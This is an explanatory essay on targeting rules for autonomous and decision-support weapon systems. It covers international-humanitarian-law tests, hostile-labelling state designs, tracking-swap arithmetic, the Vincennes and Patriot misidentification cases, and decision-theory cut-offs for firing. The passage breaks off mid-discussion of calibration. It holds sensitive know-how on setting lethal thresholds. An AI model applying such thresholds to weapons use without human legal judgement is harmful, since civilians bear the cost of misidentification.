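# Civilian-harm thresholds, hostile-actor rules and abort rules in autonomous targeting systems

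## What targeting rules decide, and what the law requires of them

A targeting rule is a written condition that helps determine whether an armed force attacks something. Such rules appear in treaties and in a force's own orders, and some are now written into software as thresholds and target descriptions that a program checks against sensor data. The program may only advise an officer, or it may be part of an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In both cases, people must first specify who counts as an enemy, how much harm to civilians is acceptable and when an attack must stop.

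### One attack on one street

The following case is invented, numbers included.

An army holds a small base outside a town. At 14:00 somebody fires three mortar rounds at the base from an orchard. An armed drone's camera shows a grey pickup leaving the orchard with four men in it. The drone follows, loses the pickup for ninety seconds behind some warehouses, and finds a grey pickup on the far side. Recognition software scores the match at 0.8, meaning an 80% chance that this is the same vehicle. By 14:10 the pickup is moving slowly down a shopping street.

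The drone carries one missile with a flight time of 20 seconds. For the first 12 seconds, an operator or a program can steer the missile into a vacant lot. A strike on the street would kill an estimated two civilians. In about three minutes the pickup should reach open road, where the estimate is close to zero, though it might disappear into a garage first.

A rule set answers whether the pickup is a lawful target, how certain that judgment is, who else would be hurt, whether that harm is acceptable, and whether the missile must divert to the vacant lot if children come round the corner nine seconds after launch. The pickup is a lawful target if the men fired the mortar, but not if they are farmers who fled the noise. The 0.8 score applies only to the vehicle and not to what the men were doing in the orchard, so the real uncertainty is larger than the score indicates. The figure of two covers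 only bystanders and assumes that the four passengers are fighters. A rule set also decides the questions its drafters forgot, because if it has no rule for breaking off an attack, the missile continues to its target.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but customary law binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, reports general agreement that the Protocol's proportionality rule is also customary law. It is less clear whether the customary rule has exactly the same content. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also treats the rules on the conduct of fighting as customary law, both in wars between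 states and in civil wars.

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 adds that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object such as the pickup is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances.

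This test involves no balancing. The Swedish organisation Diakonia explains in its guide to the subject that the law bans direct attacks on civilians outright, so no proportionality assessment arises. The order of the checks therefore matters. If a program multiplied everything into one score, the high value of a mortar crew could make up for a poor identification, which the law does not allow.

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I bans an attack if the expected incidental harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Incidental harm means civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property that the attack causes without aiming at them. The treaty sets no numerical limit on this harm and gives no formula for weighing it against the military advantage.

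Gillard calls "excessive" a wide but not indeterminate standard, and explains why it is hard to define more precisely. Military manuals mostly copy the treaty's wording or give examples too extreme to clarify it, and forces often keep secret the details of which real attacks they considered lawful. Forces' own limits are sometimes public, but many are stricter than the law. NATO, for instance, set a "zero civilian casualty allowance" for its Libya operation. Gillard declines to treat practice under such policies as evidence of the legal limit, which seems right. The same caution applies to any casualty figure in a targeting program, because it may be a policy choice even if its label sounds legal.

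The comparison is between the harm "expected" and the advantage "anticipated" before the attack, not the actual results. Gillard's test for expected harm is whether it was reasonably foreseeable. If the missile hits the pickup, sets off a store of gas cylinders that nobody could have known about, and kills nine people in a shop, the attack may still have been lawful. But if the estimate was nine deaths, and the commander judged that excessive and fired anyway, the commander broke the rule even if the street happened to be empty and nobody died.

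So a count of the dead cannot show by itself whether a rule set kept to the law. A reviewer also needs a record of what the people and the software had in front of them at the time. (A long run of strikes that each kill more people than the estimate is another matter, since after a while the excess is foreseeable.)

Article 57 sets out the third duty, precautions. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances prevent it, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. According to an ICRC report on an expert meeting about proportionality, incidental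 harm can be lawful only if the attacker both took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

In the pickup example, say the commander concludes that two civilian deaths would not be excessive for a mortar crew that is shelling the base. The strike passes the proportionality test, but an open road is three minutes away, and a strike there would probably kill no bystanders. If waiting is feasible, striking the pickup on the street is still unlawful. Whether it is feasible depends on the garage, because the law lets a commander weigh the chance of losing the target. A program that checked only whether expected deaths stayed under a ceiling would not check whether waiting was feasible.

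### Where each rule falls in the targeting cycle

Armed forces work through these duties in a planning routine called the targeting cycle. The US manual on targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the cycle into six phases, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still has lessons on the same six. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a position paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, works out which legal tests apply in which phase, with the aim of building the tests into a machine. It describes a hypothetical system and does not claim that anyone could build the parts.

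| Phase | What people do | Legal test | The pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets aims, priorities and identification criteria | None, according to Kwik and colleagues | Mortar crews go on the priority list, with a description of what counts as one |
| 2. Target development | Analysts examine and check possible targets | Distinction; choice of the least harmful among similar targets | Is this the vehicle from the orchard, and did these men fire? |
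| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match weapons to targets and estimate the effects | Proportionality; minimising harm; bans on particular weapons | Two deaths on the street, almost none on the road |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander approves targets and assigns units | Repeat of the earlier tests in more detail | Fire now, wait, or leave it |
| 5. Planning and execution | The unit plans and carries out the attack | Further re-checks until nobody can undo the attack | The 12 seconds in which the missile can still turn away |
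| 6. Assessment | Staff examine the results | No fresh test of the finished attack; the findings inform the next one | Who was in the pickup, and who else was hit? |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the targeting cycle as neither time-constrained nor rigidly sequential. They separate deliberate targeting, for targets that planners already know about, from dynamic targeting, for those that appear during current operations. Nobody planned for the pickup, so it falls under dynamic targeting. Phase 1 happened weeks ago, and phases 2 to 5 have to fit into about three minutes.

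US doctrine applies the same general intelligence standards to deliberate and dynamic targets, but accepts that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it. Gillard makes a similar point about the law. The legal duties apply to every attack, but the information reasonably available and the precautions that are feasible vary.

The "none" in the first row is questionable for an automated system, because a good part of distinction then happens in phase 1. The entry is reasonable for a human staff, who will apply a commander's guidance with some sense of its purpose. But a program would apply the commander's phase 1 identification criteria literally. If the criterion is "vehicle leaving a firing position with two or more occupants", the fleeing farmers already count as a mortar crew before phase 2 starts.

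### Three places where the rules run

The invented attack has room for three quite different machines.

If the base had a gun to fire at the 14:00 mortar rounds, the gun would have to fire automatically, because no crew could react in time. The Phalanx gun on American warships is a defensive system of this kind. Once its crew has switched it to automatic, it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without an order for each shot. In that mode it fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, which Outlook India (2026) reports as one that can select and apply force to targets without further human intervention after activation.

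The defensive gun is less troubling because hardly anything civilian shares the speed and path of a mortar shell in flight, so distinction is almost a matter of measuring them. Distinction gets harder if an airliner can cross the area the radar covers, and any civilian harm from bullets that fall on the town still counts as incidental. Kwik and colleagues would let a system skip the proportionality and minimisation tests where civilian harm does not come into play, as in an area with only military forces present, but a gun next to a town doesn't obviously qualify.

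The task is much harder for a weapon that chooses its target after launch. Suppose the army had sent a drone to circle over the district until it detected a grey pickup carrying three or more men, and then dive into it. The drone would compare the shapes, heat or movement it sensed with a stored description called the target profile. Whoever launched it would not know which pickup it would hit, or on which street.

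Outlook India, relaying a New York Times investigation, describes a similar case in which a Russian drone struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Operators directed the drone to the gas station, and onboard software then appears to have picked the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. The software's role is a plausible inference from recovered wreckage, including an Nvidia computer, and from the assessment of Ukrainian officials and outside specialists. Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

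Decision-support systems, the third kind, propose or rank targets for a person to approve. Here the software shows an officer the pickup, the 0.8 and the estimate of two deaths, and the officer decides. Israel's military describes its own tools in roughly these terms, according to Outlook India. By its account, software cross-references information, analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. It is unclear from this account how much checking an approval involves.

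The boundary between the second and third kinds depends on who picks the target, however advanced the guidance is. Ukraine's defence ministry reported an interceptor drone that can chase and engage an incoming attack drone largely by itself, but only after an operator selects the target and gives the command.

Few of these systems would run every test in the table. Kwik and colleagues suggest that a decision aid might need only target sorting and the harm estimate, and a smart missile perhaps only the proportionality calculation. A legal reviewer would therefore do better to start by asking who or what performs each test than by asking whether the system complies with the law. A test will not be done if the designers left it to the operator and the operator assumed the software did it.

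### Human judgement, earlier

In all three kinds of system, people choose in advance the target profile, the minimum identification score, the area and hours of operation, the limit on expected civilian deaths, and the conditions for breaking off. Automation moves human judgement earlier, but how much earlier depends on the system. With decision support, an officer still judges the case at the time, though a threshold set by someone else determined whether the pickup appeared on the screen. With the circling drone, the last human judgement comes at launch, unless an operator can still intervene.

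Setting a casualty limit in advance lets a commander and a lawyer debate it for a week, which a drone crew with three minutes cannot do. But they are judging a class of situations, such as "pickups in this district this month", and the attack happens in one of them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that estimates from phase 3 hold for particular conditions and that relatively minor variations can affect them. They had in mind human planners, who can notice such variations, whereas a program detects only those that someone told it to measure.

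Lawyers disagree about whether the law permits this shift. On one reading, Article 57 prescribes an analysis, which a machine may perform if it does so well enough. But the article is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which suggests people, and many critics think the judgements involved are too subjective for software. US doctrine partly supports the critics, because under it the decision to authorise a strike that may harm civilians will not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process". If a weapon picks its target after launch, any non-numeric part of that decision has to be made before launch, since nobody is there to make it later.

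At a Sanremo roundtable held by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), one speaker argued that the duty to take precautions usually lasts until the attack, sometimes continues during it, and falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to act. The speaker saw no basis in the treaty for some states' declarations that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level. If nobody can recall the weapon, the practical ability to act ends at launch, so the duty falls mainly on the people who set it up. Suppose the program's minimum match score is 0.75 and the weapon fires on a pickup that scored 0.8. The person who chose 0.75 took part in the decision to fire, though they had never seen the street.

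## Marking an actor as hostile after an attack

The simplest rule for marking an actor as hostile after an attack is "if X attacks, mark X hostile". Soldiers use something close to this rule, but they also have to decide who X is, and they usually notice when X has stopped fighting. The rule has no step for identifying the attacker or removing the label, so a program that ran it could label the wrong target and would keep the label in place until someone switched the program off.

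### Conduct and status

The US military's standing rules of engagement, its default orders on the use of force, let units treat people as hostile either for what they do or for the force they belong to. The 2005 edition, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in censored form, defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated people and property. Force that directly obstructs the forces' mission also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of either kind. A unit that faces a hostile act or hostile intent may defend itself, and should give a warning and a chance to withdraw when time and circumstances permit.

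"Imminent" is hard to define. Under the standing rules, it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous" and depends on all the facts known at the time. The part on naval operations adds that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper on rules of engagement for cyber conflict, lists massing troops at a border and the tactical use of fire-control radar, which aims a weapon, as actions that can show hostile intent. It excludes isolated verbal threats and threats that a state conveys only by moving troops. An officer can perhaps tell massing from moving without fixed thresholds, but a program needs a number of troops, a distance and a period, which someone has to invent.

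The other ground for attack is a declaration that a force is hostile, which only a limited set of authorities can make. American units may then attack the force's members without waiting for them to do anything. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), which the US Army publishes for its lawyers, describes this as a shift in the basis for attack "from conduct to status". Units still may not attack members who are surrendering or whom wounds or sickness have put out of action.

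By 14:10 the grounds lead to different answers about the pickup. The mortar fire was clearly a hostile act, but the standing rules authorise self-defence and pursuit only while the other side keeps committing hostile acts or showing hostile intent. The four men driving slowly past shops may be heading to another firing point or going home. If the authorities had declared the mortar group a hostile force, what would matter is whether the men belonged to it, regardless of their plans, and the drone's camera cannot show that.

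### "For such time"

Rules of engagement cannot make a civilian a lawful target. The American definition of a declared hostile force includes civilian forces, so whoever makes the declaration also has to check it against the law. Civilians lose their protection only "for such time" as they take a direct part in the fighting. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law and the Challenge of AI-Mediated Civilian* (2026) explains that the test for direct participation concerns an individual's specific acts rather than the general conduct of the war.

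The usual starting point for applying the direct-participation rule is the ICRC's 2009 guidance, written by the lawyer Nils Melzer. An act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one party to the conflict at the expense of another. Participation includes travel to and from the attack and ends once the person has separated from the operation, for instance by hiding the weapon and going back to ordinary work. Under the guidance, people whose continuous function in an armed group is to fight can also be targeted between attacks. Some governments, including that of the United States, dispute parts of the guidance, especially the idea that someone who farms by day and fights by night regains protection every morning.

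Three rules may therefore apply to the same four men, and they differ in how long they allow an attack. Under self-defence, the authority to shoot may have lapsed as the men left the orchard. Under the rule on direct participation in hostilities, a civilian who fired the mortar remains a lawful target on the drive back and stops being one at some point after parking. Targeting based on membership of a hostile force has no such end point. A single "hostile" flag in a program doesn't record which rule applies, and it will tend to last as long as the most lasting rule allows.

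### The rule as a set of states

A safer design replaces the flag with a set of states, each with conditions for entering and leaving it. The illustrative version below is based on the legal tests, and no armed force is known to use it. A "track" is the software's record of one moving object.

| State | Entry | Exit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed civilian | Default for every new track | Evidence of an attack, or of membership in a declared hostile force | None |
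| Suspect | An attack came from about this place, but who fired, or why, is unclear | Evidence settles the question | After a set time, back to presumed civilian |
| Hostile by conduct | Evidence ties this person to an attack that is under way or imminent | Surrender, disabling wounds, or an end to taking part | A set time after the last hostile act, unless a person renews it |
| Hostile by declaration | Evidence shows membership in a declared hostile force | Surrender, disabling wounds, correction of a mistake, or withdrawal of the declaration | The review date in the order |
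| Out of the fight | Clear surrender, disabling wounds or capture | The person fights again or tries to escape | None |
| Track lost | The sensor loses the person, or may have confused them with somebody else | A fresh identification, made from scratch | Soon, back to presumed civilian |

Only the two hostile states permit an attack, and the attack must still pass the proportionality and precautions tests. The default comes from Additional Protocol I, under which a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Probability thresholds determine how much evidence it takes to leave the default.

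The expiry time is the hardest setting for a commander to choose. If the hostile label expires two minutes after the last shot, a mortar crew can outlast it by holding fire for three minutes, but if it lasts a week, the drone may strike a man who quit fighting days earlier. No single duration suits every case, which is a reason to have a person renew the label and record why.

### Who fired, and was it an attack?

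Sensors usually detect an attack before they detect who carried it out. A base's radar might trace mortar rounds to an orchard, and a drone might find a pickup leaving it, but linking the pickup to the mortar relies on a guess about what people do after firing one. They tend to drive away, but so does anyone else who was nearby, so the pickup's departure is weak evidence that its occupants fired the mortar.

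Not every shot is an attack. People fire rifles to celebrate weddings, shoot at wolves, and shoot at drones over their fields because they think a thief is flying them. Allied troops get lost and fire on friendly forces by mistake. A soldier who is unsure can sometimes find out more. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* describes checkpoints where signs, barriers, lasers and warning shots slow an approaching car, partly because the driver's reaction helps soldiers judge the driver's intent. An armed robot could follow the same procedure, but like a soldier, it could mistake a driver with bad brakes for an attacker.

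Suppose a patrol with an armed robot passes six people with rifles outside a walled farmhouse, and one of them fires a single shot at the patrol. The shooter and two of the others belong to an armed group. The other three live in the house and carry rifles because looters came last week. The robot's software has no information about who these people are or why they are armed.

- If the rule marks only the shooter, it marks one fighter and misses two.
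- If it marks every armed person within 20 metres of the shot, it marks all six, and half of them wrongly.
- If the microphones can place the shot only to within a few metres, and three people are standing there, even the narrow rule has to pick one of three. With nothing else to go on, it picks the wrong person two times in three.

Once the robot shoots, the householders think the looters are back and return fire. Under the American definition, that is a hostile act whatever their reason for shooting, and the patrol may defend itself. Under the ICRC guidance, purpose matters, and defending yourself or your family against unlawful violence is not direct participation. Whether these householders qualify is arguable, since the patrol isn't a gang of looters. But a log of the incident would show six armed people firing at the patrol, which would seem to justify the rule that marked all six as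 hostile, although three of them joined in because the robot fired.

An entry condition that required separate evidence about each person would avoid some of this. It would also be slower, and the two fighters the rule missed might use the delay to shoot someone in the patrol. Treating them as suspects at least keeps the cameras on them, and a soldier under fire keeps the right of self-defence against whoever is shooting.

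### Companions and "supporting structures"

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher, proposed a protocol that explicitly handles several of these transitions. He offered it as an alternative to roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which blocks impermissible attacks after a weapon's software has proposed them. In Musandu's design, the weapon attacks only when its record of the target satisfies a rule.

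He calls this record a codified key. Every time the weapon senses a target, it generates a new time-stamped key, even for a target it has sensed before. The key's segments hold, among other things, the sensor readings, the keys of other targets nearby, whether the target is hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined, whether it is a combatant, and whether it is active or neutralised. Software then compares the key with fourteen switching rules. If a key triggers more than one rule, the command module registers a "key clash", cancels whatever it has not yet carried out, and waits for another key.

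Some of this is sensible. Fresh keys mean an old judgment need not be permanent, and a clash makes the weapon wait instead of shoot. Under a "target-surrendered" rule, the weapon continues to track but does not attack a person who has complied with a demand to surrender. Under a "mistaken-abort" rule, a missile in flight turns away when its sensors show that the person thought to be planting a roadside bomb is a toddler playing marbles.

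The rules that start attacks are much looser. Under the attack-aggressor rule, a weapon that detects hostile action attacks the aggressor "or their supporting structures". Musandu does not define the phrase, which could cover an ammunition store, a farmhouse, or a cousin who lent the aggressor a pickup. Attacking each would require a separate legal justification. A building has to qualify as a military objective in its own right, and a house that somebody fired from may have no military use an hour later. The cousin would be a lawful target only if personally taking a direct part in hostilities, which generally does not include lending a pickup to a relative.

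The "Gotcha" rule goes further by letting the weapon attack a target that has committed no hostile act, once the weapon has learned from the target's characteristics and behaviour that it is hostile. Software can learn such patterns, but the fleeing farmers would also fit the pattern of a mortar crew. Elsewhere in the paper, Musandu writes that unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns without labelled examples, may restrain a lethal action but should never start one. He doesn't explain how the "Gotcha" rule would learn within that limit.

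Musandu also warns of "induced attacks", in which tampering or deception makes the weapon fire. The attack-aggressor rule makes these attacks easy to cause, because anyone who wants a building destroyed could fire a few rounds from its roof and then leave.

His paper contains no code or trials, and he says that the choice of learning methods would depend on the hardware. It is best read as an early list of the transitions a designer has to consider. None of the fourteen rules mentions wounds, so an injured fighter would depend for protection on a general rule against attacks that the laws of war forbid.

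### Taking the label off

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they abstain from hostile acts and do not try to escape. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that surrender is less of an obstacle for machines than critics suppose. The law requires a clear outward sign, such as raised hands or a white flag, and software can recognise such signs without inferring what the person is thinking. According to the article, some existing platforms already do.

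That is a fair answer to the claim that machines can never respect surrender, but a particular weapon still might not, since a seeker that registers only heat or radar echoes cannot detect a white flag. Musandu's version has a different flaw, because it waits for compliance with a demand, though Article 41 does not require one.

Wounds are harder to judge, because a bleeding soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target, and one lying still may be dead, unconscious or taking aim. The same article points out that attackers are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them, so less is expected of a pilot attacking a trench than of an infantryman in it. But a machine's makers choose its sensors. If they leave out a camera that would have shown that a man on the ground was unarmed, it seems too generous to excuse the attack because the machine lacked that information.

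Losing track of an actor is probably a common way for a hostile label to become wrong. Devitt (2022) reports that the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, studied more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and sorted them into twelve pathways. In one pathway, called miscorrelation, the military has correct information about a threat, such as a vehicle with fighters in it, but attaches that information to the wrong vehicle. The same error could happen during the ninety seconds behind the warehouses.

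The arithmetic is simple enough to do in advance. Suppose a tracker follows a marked man through a market, and each time he crosses another person's path there is a 2% chance that the tracker swaps the two. The chance of no swap at one crossing is 0.98. If the crossings are independent, the chance of no swap in ten is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.82. That leaves an 18% chance of at least one swap. (Two swaps can cancel out, but not often. If the same two men crossed paths all ten times, the label would still end up on the wrong one about 17% of the time.)

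| Crossings | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |

A designer who accepted no more than a 5% chance of a swap would therefore have to make the label expire at the third crossing, however little time had passed. A time limit alone would not be enough, because a man can cross ten paths in a minute at a bus station and none in an hour on a country road. Real crossings are also not independent. A tracker will repeatedly mix up two men in similar jackets, so an average swap rate of 2% may hide a much higher rate among people who look alike.

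After a swap, the tracker may follow the wrong man without interruption. A confidence score that measures how smoothly the track continues will then be high, and the operator will have no sign of the swap.

The opposite error is to split one object into several. Devitt recounts how an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software kept reclassifying her as separate cars leaving the highway instead of tracking her as one continuous object. The same fault could cause a weapon to lose the record of a surrender. For example, a man might drop his rifle, raise his hands and walk behind a wall. If the weapon loses track of him there, it could treat him as a new person when he comes out the other side, close to where the shots came from. When a system loses track of someone, it should therefore cancel a hostile label but keep a protective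 one, and apply the protective label to anyone who might be the person who surrendered.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after mistaking the airliner for an F-14 fighter, killing all 290 people on board. In his endorsement to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, goes through the cues one at a time.

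The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft. The crew first labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile". Then an operator reported a Mode II signal, one of the coded replies that aircraft send to identify themselves. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code, and they changed the label to "F-14". But the airliner was not sending Mode II. Crowe thought the equipment might have picked up another aircraft, because the operator had pointed it at the Bandar Abbas area and it did not automatically follow the moving target. If so, the crew had matched a real signal to the wrong aircraft, an error called miscorrelation.

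The aircraft kept approaching and did not answer radio warnings. In the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, but it was above 13,000 feet and had been climbing. The investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for the mistake.

The software played a smaller part than people often assume. Humans supplied the F-14 label and the false descent. The Aegis combat system, which tracked the aircraft, recorded accurate data and was not designed to identify aircraft types. But its displays did not make the important data easy to pick out. Crowe recommended looking at a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and more work on how the system presents information when time is short.

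Crowe did not think that the errors decided the outcome. He wrote that without the F-14 report, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was defending the captain, so his judgment deserves some caution, and a correct report that the aircraft was climbing might have made the captain hesitate for a few seconds. But if Crowe was right, the main cause was the default assumption of hostility. The assumption applied to an aircraft because it had taken off from a suspect airfield and was flying towards the ship, and it would be dropped only if the aircraft proved itself harmless within five minutes.

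Crowe also thought the captain had every right to suspect a link between the aircraft and the gunboats until somebody proved otherwise. The hostile label thus spread from the gunboats that had attacked to an aircraft thought to be accompanying them. He placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it.

In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had been too slow to treat the aircraft as hostile, and new rules of engagement then stressed that American commanders did not have to wait for somebody to shoot at them. Lowering the bar in this way makes it more likely that a crew will treat a harmless aircraft as hostile. About fourteen months after the Stark attack, the USS Vincennes made that mistake in the crowded Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner.

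The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the inquiry faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. The Secretary of Defense ordered an administrative censure withdrawn.

### The Patriot attacks of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had misclassified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The programmed criteria covered many such missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq might fire, and the Tornado matched them as it came in to land.

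The Tornado's identification equipment gave no reply, probably because it had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute and fired in self-defence. According to the board, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The software could therefore reverse a hostile classification.

On 2 April another Patriot engagement killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, again after the system misidentified an aircraft as a missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the identification equipment's poor performance and the largely automatic operation, in which crews had learned to trust the software. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired at a friendly Patriot battery's radar after the jet's warning equipment indicated that a radar had locked on to it. Fire-control radar is a textbook sign of hostile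 intent.

On the Vincennes, people misreported accurate machine data, whereas in Kuwait they approved a label that the machine had got wrong. The people in Kuwait had a minute to decide and had received no identification reply, so they had little evidence against the label.

### When fast labelling makes sense

Automatic labelling may still be justified in defence against missiles. If a missile flies at 300 metres per second and the radar detects it 6 kilometres away, the crew has 20 seconds before impact, and the interceptor needs part of that time. If the crew had to wait for an officer to weigh the evidence, the missile would in practice hit before they could stop it.

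Labelling the target as hostile is also easier. The incoming missile is itself the attack, so nobody has to work out who caused an explosion. The missile can't surrender, and the label applies only as long as the missile exists. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that anti-missile systems that pick targets by speed and heading are predictable, and that their mistakes are predictable too if the systems are reliable. A commander can learn in advance what else in the area moves at similar speeds and headings.

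The Tornado shows how much depends on that last step. The argument for speed holds when the criteria are narrow enough to exclude the aircraft that fly nearby and the battery can check friendly flight paths before switching to automatic. It is weaker for slower targets, because a contact five minutes away leaves time to recheck its altitude.

The argument also doesn't extend to whoever launched the missile. A gun at the base could reasonably mark an incoming mortar round as hostile in a fraction of a second. But if the same program then applied that label to the orchard, and from there to a grey pickup, it would be labelling people based on a measurement of a shell. There was also less need to hurry, since the drone had ten minutes, while the gun has to fire before the round lands.

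## How certain an identification must be

Someone has to decide how much evidence a hostile label requires. Basic decision theory shows what they commit to when they choose a cut-off.

### A threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, B the gain from attacking a lawful target, and C the cost of killing people who were not one. Count holding fire as zero. An attack then gains B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it does more good than harm when

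p·B > (1 − p)·C

The right-hand side is C − p·C. Adding p·C to both sides gives p·(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. If a wrongful killing is exactly as bad as a rightful one is useful, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. The value of C is a moral judgement and cannot be derived from the formula. Two commanders who agree on every fact about the pickup may still disagree about firing because they disagree about how bad it is to kill a farmer.

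The formula can also be used to work out the value judgment behind a given threshold. Programming a system to fire at any probability above 0.75 implies that a wrongful killing is three times as bad as a rightful one is useful, whether or not the person who set the threshold considered that ratio.

For the grey pickup, p is lower than the match score of 0.8. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the men who left the orchard fired the mortar. Then p is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and firing makes sense only if killing four farmers costs less than about 1.3 times what killing a mortar crew gains. (C covers only the people in the pickup. The two bystanders fall under the proportionality test.)

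B accounts for whatever the target would do if spared, so it is larger when the threat is urgent. Thorne (2020), in *Warriors and War Algorithms*, relays a Marine's account of how his team killed a civilian who they believed was throwing a grenade but who was holding a shoe. If it had been a grenade, hesitating might have led to several deaths, so B was large and the threshold low. A low threshold also means that some of the people shot will pose no threat. An armed robot on its own has no life to lose, so B is smaller and the robot should need more evidence than a marine would.

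The rule treats the choice as now or never, though a crew can often wait and look again.

### Why most flagged people can be civilians

The probability p that a flagged person is a fighter depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the proportion of fighters among the people it observes. Suppose that 1% of them are fighters, and that the classifier flags 90% of fighters and 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 90 of the 100 fighters and 99 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 189 flagged people, or 48%, would be fighters.

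That share varies greatly with the base rate, the proportion of fighters in the crowd, even with the same classifier.

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |

An error rate means little unless its denominator is stated. The roughly 10% reported for Lavender, an Israeli program that marked suspected militants, would be far worse as a share of all civilians than as a share of the people marked.

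The law professor Charles Trumbull gives a similar example in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). His invented drone recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes 10% of school buses for them. If it comes across 100 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, it will attack 99 vehicles and one bus. With the numbers reversed, it will attack about ten of each. Trumbull suggests flying it at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it 500 feet from schools, where the buses park. Flying at night mainly lowers C, while avoiding schools raises p by keeping buses out of the drone's sight. Neither requires a better classifier. (Somebody would have to check that displaced families are not sleeping in the buses.)

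If a second classifier with the same accuracy examines the 189 flagged people, and its errors are independent of the first's, it will flag 81 of the 90 fighters and about one of the 99 others. Fighters then make up 99% of the people flagged by both classifiers, but the process misses 19 of the original 100 fighters.

If the second classifier repeats the first one's errors, it flags the same 189 people and the share of fighters stays at 48%. Most real cases are somewhere in between. If it repeats only a tenth of the wrongful flags, about 10 civilians remain alongside the 81 fighters, and the share is 89%, just under a 90% threshold. Two algorithms that share a camera can both misclassify a man with a pipe at dusk as a man with a rifle. An analyst who knows that the software has flagged the man isn't judging independently either.

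### When a score is a probability

Recognition software gives each possible match a score between 0 and 1, but the score may only rank likely matches above unlikely ones rather than give the probability that a match is correct. The score is calibrated if it equals that probability, so that about 80% of cases scored about 0.8 are correct matches. Testers check this by collecting cases at each score and finding out how many were correct. If 200 vehicles in the district scored about 0.8 and only 110 were the right vehicle, a score of 0.8 there means a 55% chance of a correct match. The pickup's p then drops from 56% to 39%.

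A classifier that is well calibrated in one place may not be in another. Suppose the maker tested it on a set in which half the people were fighters, and 90% of those who scored 0.9 were fighters. Because the two groups were the same size, a fighter was nine times as likely as anyone else to score 0.9. If that ratio holds in a district with one fighter for every 99 other people, the odds that someone who scores 0.9 is a fighter are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

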